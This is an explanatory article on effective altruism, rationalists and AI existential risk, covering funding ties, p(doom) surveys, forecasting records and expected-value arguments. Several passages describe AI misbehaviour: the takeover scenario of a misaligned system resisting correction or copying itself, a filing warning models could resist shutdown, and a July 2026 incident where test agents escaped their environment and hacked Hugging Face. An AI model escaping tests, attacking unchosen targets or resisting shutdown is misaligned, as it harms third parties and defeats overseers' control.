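# Effective altruism, the AI existential-risk community and the charges of pessimism, naivety and control

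## Effective altruists, rationalists and the AI safety community

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. It began with charity for the world's poorest people. Some of its members, together with a related online community who call themselves rationalists, were also among the first to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. They call such dangers existential risks. Critics call these people "doomers" and say they are naive about technology and politics and want to control what everyone else may do.

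The people facing these charges are a mixed group. Some donate to malaria charities and have never worked on AI. Others build AI for a living, and still others campaign to stop them. A charge that fits one group may not fit another, so it helps to know where each came from.

### From a drowning child to three causes

Effective altruism starts from an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. Most people agree that someone who passes a drowning child ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference. If that is right, people who can save a life abroad by giving up some comfort have much the same duty to do it. The news agency AFP summarised the argument this way in an October 2026 guide to the movement, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried.

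Effective altruists took up the separate question of which charities should get the money. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), Singer recalls speaking less than twenty years earlier with a small group of Oxford students who wanted to act on his 1972 essay. He says they compared charities and found that some are hundreds of times as effective as others. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good individual charities do. According to Open Philanthropy, the two had been trying to give their own money away well and wanted to help donors who had as little time for research as they did. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" and the Centre for Effective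 Altruism both date from 2011, according to Quartz's *Effective Altruism is trying to save the world from the robot apocalypse*.

The standard example of a good EA donation is a mosquito net, which costs very little and may save a life. GiveWell says donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends and estimates that the money will save over 340,000 lives, or roughly $7,600 a life. Such estimates can be wrong. *Inside effective altruism*, a 2022 article in MIT Technology Review, reported that GiveWell long ranked deworming drugs among its top causes because of a 2004 study that other researchers later criticized or failed to replicate. GiveWell still sent deworming charities more than $12 million in 2022.

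Effective altruists try to choose causes the same way they choose charities. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) describes them as looking for problems that are large, neglected by others and possible to reduce with money. These criteria don't limit them to poverty. Richard Chappell, a University of Miami philosopher who supports the movement, told AFP that it now has three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and "the most controversial one", global catastrophic risk.

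### How AI entered the movement

The rationalists' worry about AI did not come out of effective altruism's work on evaluating charities. Their community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, and its members care a good deal about reasoning well under uncertainty and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s, before the name "effective altruism" existed, that a superintelligent AI, one far more able than any human, could wipe out humanity. The Berkeley organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did early research on the problem. Singer points out that Alan Turing had already raised the worry in the 1950s.

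Longtermism, the view that affecting the long-run future for the better is a key moral priority, brought effective altruists and rationalists together. Longtermists extend Singer's argument that distance in space does not matter to distance in time. They argue that people not yet born count and may vastly outnumber people alive today, so an event that prevented them from existing would be worse than almost anything else. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already been studying threats to humanity as a whole, and MacAskill made the moral case to a general audience in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. An effective altruist who accepts this view has a reason to fund work on the dangers that the rationalists had been worrying about. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that longtermism "came to play a very central role" in EA, and the two memberships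 now overlap heavily.

The argument for AI existential risk, which does not depend on longtermism, is roughly that AI systems keep getting more capable, and companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every mental task, including designing further AI. Developers train these systems rather than writing their goals by hand, and training can leave a system pursuing something its makers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. When a weak system is misaligned, people notice and correct it or switch it off. A much more capable one might anticipate correction, resist it, copy itself elsewhere or act faster than anyone can follow. People could then lose control permanently, and one possible result is extinction.

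Some early steps in the argument are no longer speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, registered to sell shares that autumn, it told investors that AI models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that more autonomous systems might act harmfully "independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A break-in that people discover and repair is still far from a permanent loss of control, and that last step remains the hardest part of the argument to test.

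If the danger from AI is only years away, it threatens people alive now, and nobody needs a theory about future generations to care about it. Singer has come round to a similar view. He has often criticised some effective altruists for paying what he sees as too much attention to extinction by AI, and he says he has never been a doomer. But he also writes that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question.

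### The ties to AI companies

Critics who treat EA and the AI industry's safety wing as one thing usually begin with the donors. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Their main adviser, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell. By 2022 it had directed $260 million to work on risks from advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has given to MIRI and co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge.

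Effective altruists played a smaller part in founding OpenAI than critics sometimes suggest. Elon Musk helped create the organisation in 2015 because he feared what AI might do, and EA money arrived two years later. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. The funder said openly that it was paying for access. It expected OpenAI to matter a great deal if powerful AI came early, and it valued the partnership more than anything the money would buy. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

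The ties to Anthropic are much deeper. The Amodeis co-founded it after leaving OpenAI. Daniela Amodei, its president, is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a March 2025 post on the movement's own forum, gives the fullest list of the other links. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who later went to prison for fraud, were early investors. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on the trust that can, at least on paper, exercise significant control over the company. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former Anthropic staff who have signed the pledge. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic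 employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Anthropic's leaders nevertheless distance themselves from effective altruism. Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to MacAskill, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported these denials after they had gained political weight because the Trump administration had begun attacking the movement by name. *This obscure philosophy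 has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) likewise found that neither Amodei had ever identified as an effective altruist.

The forum post argues that the Amodeis are free to refuse the label but dishonest to imply that they have little connection to EA. One commenter quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, where the couple wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism"; others thought it a low blow to bring that up. An Anthropic employee who identifies with EA called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than actual EA organisations, and found the Wired quotations misleading when read alone. The employee's view seems about right. EA has no leader and no membership roll, so anyone can truthfully deny being a member, and the denial is weak evidence about where a company's staff, early money and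 ideas came from.

In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused Moskovitz of helping to fund METR, which evaluates the safety of Anthropic's models, with wealth that rises and falls with Anthropic's shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the charge without checking it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. Moskovitz replied that the shares sit "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". This answers a charge of personal enrichment but not the one about METR's funding, because the foundation can give more when Anthropic does well. A year and a half earlier, a commenter on the EA Forum had warned that a movement that expects its allies to grow rich from one company may go easy on that company, and that outsiders will discount what the movement says about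 AI policy even if it does not.

### Four groups that critics run together

Most effective altruist money has gone to causes other than AI. Robinson told AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), that global health and development "gets much more money than AI" and has for years, although AI safety now gets the most emphasis. He has an interest in saying so, but the available figures support his claim. In 2021 GiveWell directed more than $187 million to malaria nets and medicine, over two thirds of what Open Philanthropy had directed to AI risk in total up to 2022. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In a 2024 survey of some 1,850 effective altruists, 61% said they would spend the movement's resources on present suffering, while 35% preferred long-term causes,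 including AI safety. Singer, who cites the survey, adds that concern about AI has grown a great deal since.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer put those pledges at about $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the company floated in November 2026 and is now worth a little over a trillion dollars. It also notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. It is not known how much of the money will go to causes such as mosquito nets.

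Effective altruists who work inside AI companies are a much smaller set. They argue, much as Open Philanthropy did for its OpenAI grant, that the technology is coming, so people who worry about it should be close to where it is made. Other effective altruists think this reasoning has gone badly wrong, and the Anthropic employee on the forum said that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with EA.

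Some safety researchers and scientists have no EA background. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, came to the subject after a career in neural networks. Critics can easily overlook such people because funding makes it hard to tell who belongs to EA. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that much of its AI work aimed to build up a general field, and a researcher may hold a grant from such a funder without sharing any of its philosophy.

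The last group is made up of campaigners for a halt, in organisations such as PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI. Some of them are on poor terms with EA's largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused it of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Whether or not she is right, the dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single movement working to a single plan.

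In a LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) instead divided people by what they want to do about the race to build superintelligence. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think someone will build it anyway, because of market pressure, weak regulation or China, and would rather their own company or country got there first. Camp B says "don't race", since the result may be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark, who belongs to Camp B, says the camps also differ on policy. Camp A leans towards voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those drug makers must meet before selling a medicine.

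Two public statements show the difference. People from both camps signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

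One reader of the post worried that naming two sides would harden them. Another pointed out that Camp B includes both people who never want superintelligence built and people who only want to wait, though several replied that both groups would recommend the same thing for now. A reader closer to Camp A complained that advocates of a ban had no workable account of how rival governments would agree to it and enforce it.

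Later events have challenged the scheme more than the comments did. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking for slower AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk broadly agreed. Amodei and Altman then told the UN Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone. None of the companies stopped building. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Anthropic telling investors that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". The heads of these companies now side with Camp B in asking for a slowdown that would bind everyone, but act like Camp A by racing until they get it.

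## How pessimistic these communities are about AI

Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and both run companies that are racing to build more powerful systems. Elmore takes the danger just as seriously and wants them to stop. Critics could call any of the three a "doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, so the label doesn't reliably show what a person believes or wants.

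### What critics mean by "doomer"

Someone may be called a pessimist for putting a high probability on catastrophe, talking gloomily about the future, wanting governments to slow or halt AI, or disliking technology. These don't always go together. Most of them apply to Yudkowsky. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time that data centres in countries that break limits on computing power should be "destroyed by air strike", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But he has never been against technology as such. He originally wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and later changed his mind about how safe that would be.

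Other people combine these attitudes differently. Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Anna works on safety at a leading AI company. She thinks that if the careful companies stopped, careless ones would take the lead and the chance would rise to 15%, so she wants her company to continue and spend more on testing. The subject depresses her. Ben wants a treaty that bans the largest training runs for ten years, because he thinks the extra time for research would lower the chance to 2%. He is cheerful and expects AI to cure most diseases eventually.

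Anna sounds more like a doomer, but Ben's policy views fit the label better. Their shared 10% estimate doesn't settle what to do, because they disagree about how a halt would affect the danger. Neither dislikes technology, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has made the same point about the AI safety community in general.

Support for a slowdown extends beyond the AI existential-risk community. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

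### Estimates of the danger

Anna and Ben's shared 10% is their p(doom), shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people count only extinction as such a catastrophe, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

The estimates also differ in their time limits and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, caused widespread alarm in September 2026 by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that he was giving a personal view and thinks the risk from today's models is low. Amodei's figure of 25% is for things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Marcus Williams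 of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His figure appears in a list by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). An estimate that assumes nobody will act should be higher than one that allows for people responding to the danger.

At the top of the range, Yudkowsky has put his p(doom) at 99.5%, Soares above 95%, and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy as high as 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is near the bottom and thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and LeCun agrees that such estimates are guesses.

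Groups are more informative than a handful of famous names, as long as one knows who answered and what the question was.

| When | Who answered | What they put a probability on | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| March 2026 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
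| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| October 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, from machines that outdo people at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |

The 59 leaders were going to a private meeting about existential risk and, as one would expect, gave a gloomier answer than almost anyone else. Yet half of them put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 25% or less. Their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. In an earlier poll, run by Rob Bensinger of MIRI in 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median of 20% or 30%, depending on the wording. The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore a minority view even among the people who worry most. The rest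 share the belief that a chance of 10% or 25% is far too high when the loss would be so large.

The Metaculus figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also gives Toby Ord's 2020 estimate that AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of the risk of extinction. Self-selected audiences can be far more pessimistic than either estimate. At a public event at Harvard, the typical audience answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

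The survey of AI researchers is harder to dismiss as a sample of people already worried about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Critics thought it overstated the danger, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed it alongside effective altruism's growing interest in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 15% took part. Those who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

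This is a good reply to the suggestion that activists swamped the survey, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. Grace thinks the answers matter because they refute the common assumption that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. She does not present them as reliable forecasts.

When a larger survey asked AI researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risks. Only 4% of the people approached took part, but the result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

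The 2023 answers are out of date because researchers gave them before most of the progress that has changed the debate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has been surveying AI experts and forecasters more recently. Drawing on that work in September 2026, Bloomberg concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds that it will are still worryingly high, according to a Greek-language report on Insider.gr.

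These numbers also don't show how little anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests splitting an opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to one. Someone who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so claim to know the odds as one does with a pair of dice. Someone else might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The evidence for catastrophe is still a third as strong as the evidence against it, which gives the same 25%, but this person thinks there is almost no evidence either way. Lohn thinks the second case is much closer to the truth about AI. If so, people who quote their p(doom) to a decimal place are claiming a precision they don't have, and so are people who are sure the answer is zero.

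### Disagreement among safety researchers

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the field more divided over how AI might end the world than outsiders often assume. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, argued that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that twist every request, and that an AI would take over only if a human told it to.

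Several interviewees were more worried about other outcomes. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance that AI would lock in extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that did not follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and one another. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running their own economy and leaving people something like a wildlife preserve, such as Australia.

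They were just as divided over what to do. Three wanted to slow AI down, while Turner called proposals for a pause a panicked response to threats he considers baseless. Seven stressed regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it. When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, some interviewees sounded like its critics, saying it had relied too much on theory, kept too much to itself and put people off with extreme views.

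McLean warns against reading much into the exact counts, since the interviewees did not all discuss the same topics. The sample was also skewed, because everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI, the most pessimistic part of the field, was available. Including MIRI would have made the range of opinion even wider.

### Why the worried and the unworried did not persuade each other

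The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to see whether the two sides of this dispute would disagree less after hearing each other's arguments. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, and two specialists.

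Sceptics and people worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

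Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. FRI asked both groups to look for questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had gained dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

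The two groups differed far more about how fast the world can change, so much of the apparent dispute between pessimists and optimists is about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected that in 2450. Their estimates of some kind of very bad outcome over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

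The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, and expected humans to fare no better alongside something smarter than they are. This group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations.

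Readers of the results on the EA Forum disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One thought it was to be expected, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good predictions was a very bad sign for the worried side. That is a strong objection if superforecasters are also good at predicting AI.

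### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity and about shorter-term events, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

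The people who warn about AI did somewhat better on the same question, though not well. In a public exchange in 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning an olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave it 8%. Both thought AI would probably fail.

AI progress has continued to surprise specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 both the panel's experts and its superforecasters already expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months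 earlier.

Some predictions from inside the safety community look good in hindsight. Richard Ngo told McLean that AI would get very good at short tasks long before it could work alone for a month, and that by the time it could, it "would have already published a bunch of theoretical physics papers". AI has since produced major results in mathematics while remaining much weaker at open-ended work. Other predictions look worse. Chatbots usually understand what people mean, as Turner pointed out, whereas many old stories about AI depended on a machine that took its instructions too literally.

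Overall, people who took rapid AI progress seriously have a better forecasting record than those who expected slow development. This is evidence against the charge that worried people exaggerate what AI will be able to do, but weaker evidence that they are right about its consequences.

### The break-in of July 2026

People in the safety community had long predicted that capable AI agents would do harmful things nobody had asked for in order to reach a goal. This happened on a large scale when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. About 700 agents took part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, Insider.gr reported.

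The incident closely resembles the early part of the takeover story. The agents worked together to get out of the test and onto the open internet. In 2023 Adam Gleave, one of McLean's interviewees, had answered the objection that a program could do little damage with what was then a thought experiment: "Imagine what a thousand copies of yourself, working constantly, could do."

The resemblance stops well before the ending. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, so they were using the skills it was meant to measure, but on a target OpenAI had not chosen. METR's investigation concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Nothing suggests that they were seeking lasting power over anyone. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the break-in, existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

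The episode should still shift the views of the sceptics, who said in the adversarial collaboration that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds where theory had not. The July agents did not copy themselves to escape deletion or resist being switched off, so this was not quite the demonstration the sceptics had in mind. But the agents did attack a real company without anyone ordering it, which is a good deal closer than anything available in 2023.

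### From capability to extinction

An accurate forecast of what AI can do leaves other questions open. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Fast progress is evidence against the sceptics' view on timing, and their low estimates depended partly on the assumption that change would be slow. The July break-in is some evidence about AI systems' goals and how well companies supervise those systems. Neither fast progress nor the break-in is much evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone.

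FRI found almost no correlation between how accurately its 2022 forecasters answered short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. Many of the short-term questions were about energy or weapons, so a test on AI alone might give a different result, but for now a forecaster's good record is no reason to give their view on extinction extra weight.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more basic complaint to Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She said that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, and that without this they resemble religious arguments. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, but the steps leading to extinction can be tested, and sceptics and people worried about it agreed on a few tests.

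The last step has the least evidence behind it. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, finds it easy to imagine a much cleverer AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks this badly underestimates how hard biology is. He says a virus works only if the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly are all right. Evidence from olympiad medals and break-ins at software companies doesn't settle their disagreement.

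## Tail risk and the argument from expected value

Nobody has to prove that an AI could kill everyone before deciding to guard against it. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, because a fire would ruin them. Many of those who worry about AI think about extinction in a similar way. They treat it as a tail risk, an outcome of low probability and extreme harm, and argue roughly as follows:

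1. Human extinction would be vastly bad.
2. The probability that AI causes it is not negligible.
3. People can reduce that probability.
4. So reducing it deserves high priority.

Effective altruists usually compare work on AI existential risk with other good causes by estimating its expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. By this method, a 10% chance of saving 100 people is worth as much as saving ten people for certain.

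### Working the numbers

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. About 8 billion people are alive now, so the policy saves about 8 million lives in expectation. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everybody and a 999 in 1,000 chance of making no difference, because humanity would have survived or died out anyway.

That sum leaves out everyone not yet born. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives several estimates of how many people could live in the future. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which gives 10 billion lives in each of 10,000 centuries, or 100 trillion (10^14) in total. The main estimate is 10^24, because Greaves and MacAskill think there is some chance that people will settle other planets or create conscious digital minds. Even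 with the lowest estimate, the 0.1-point cut is worth 100 billion lives, 12,500 times as many as before.

| Cut in extinction risk | Chance that it saves humanity | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 100 billion |
| 0.001 points | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 billion |
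| 0.000001 points | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million |
| 0.00000001 points | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 10,000 |

Greaves and MacAskill think that $1 billion of carefully spent money on AI safety would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by at least 0.001 percentage points. They start from a risk of 0.1%, which they consider very low, and suppose that the money would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard evidence of how much safety work achieves. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation would cut the risk by one in 10 billion.

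They also assume that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000. If AI poses a 0.1% risk of extinction and $1 billion for AI safety removes a hundredth of that risk, the money saves an expected 80,000 of the people alive now, at $12,500 each, so nets are about three times as cost-effective. If 100 trillion future people count, AI safety costs $1 a life and is far more cost-effective than nets. But someone who puts the risk at 5%, and still expects $1 billion to remove a hundredth of it, gets $250 a life without counting future people.

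The case for AI safety can hold without counting future people, but only if the danger is fairly high or the work fairly effective. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the EA Forum, roughly estimates that work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as other leading causes when only current lives count.

### How bad extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* puts survival first for a more practical reason, which is that a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems.

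Some philosophers hold that it is good to improve people's lives but not to create more people with good lives, so they don't see preventing future lives as a loss. Extinction would still kill 8 billion people, but according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, it would not be so bad on this view, since nobody exists to miss the lives that never happen.

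In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead lists the ethical questions that decide how much the longer future adds: whether it matters that people exist in future, whether each extra period of flourishing adds less than the one before, whether to discount future benefits, and whether to maximise expected value in one-off gambles at long odds. Beckstead counts the future in full and accepts the gambles, and so concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent priority. Someone who answers the questions about the future differently will get much lower figures for future people, but the 8 million expected lives among people now alive will stay the same.

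### Pascal's mugging

The hardest of Beckstead's four questions is the one about gambles. Donating $10,000 for nets will probably save two or three lives. The same donation to AI safety has a one in 10 billion chance of making any difference, but its expected value is 4,000 times as high if future people are counted. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of something enormous to a modest good that is nearly certain.

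Yudkowsky named the best-known example in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, so the people whom critics accuse of this mistake were among the first to describe it. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation. The contents of his wallet are worth one happy day, and he always maximises expected value, so he hands it over.

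Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by appealing to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect the whole future of humanity.

It seems obvious that Pascal should keep his wallet, but a general rule that lets him is hard to find. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years and is very slightly less reliable, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10^21,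 and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something big enough. Someone with a timid theory will at some point refuse a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Anyone who wants to avoid both must accept that each gamble in a series can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

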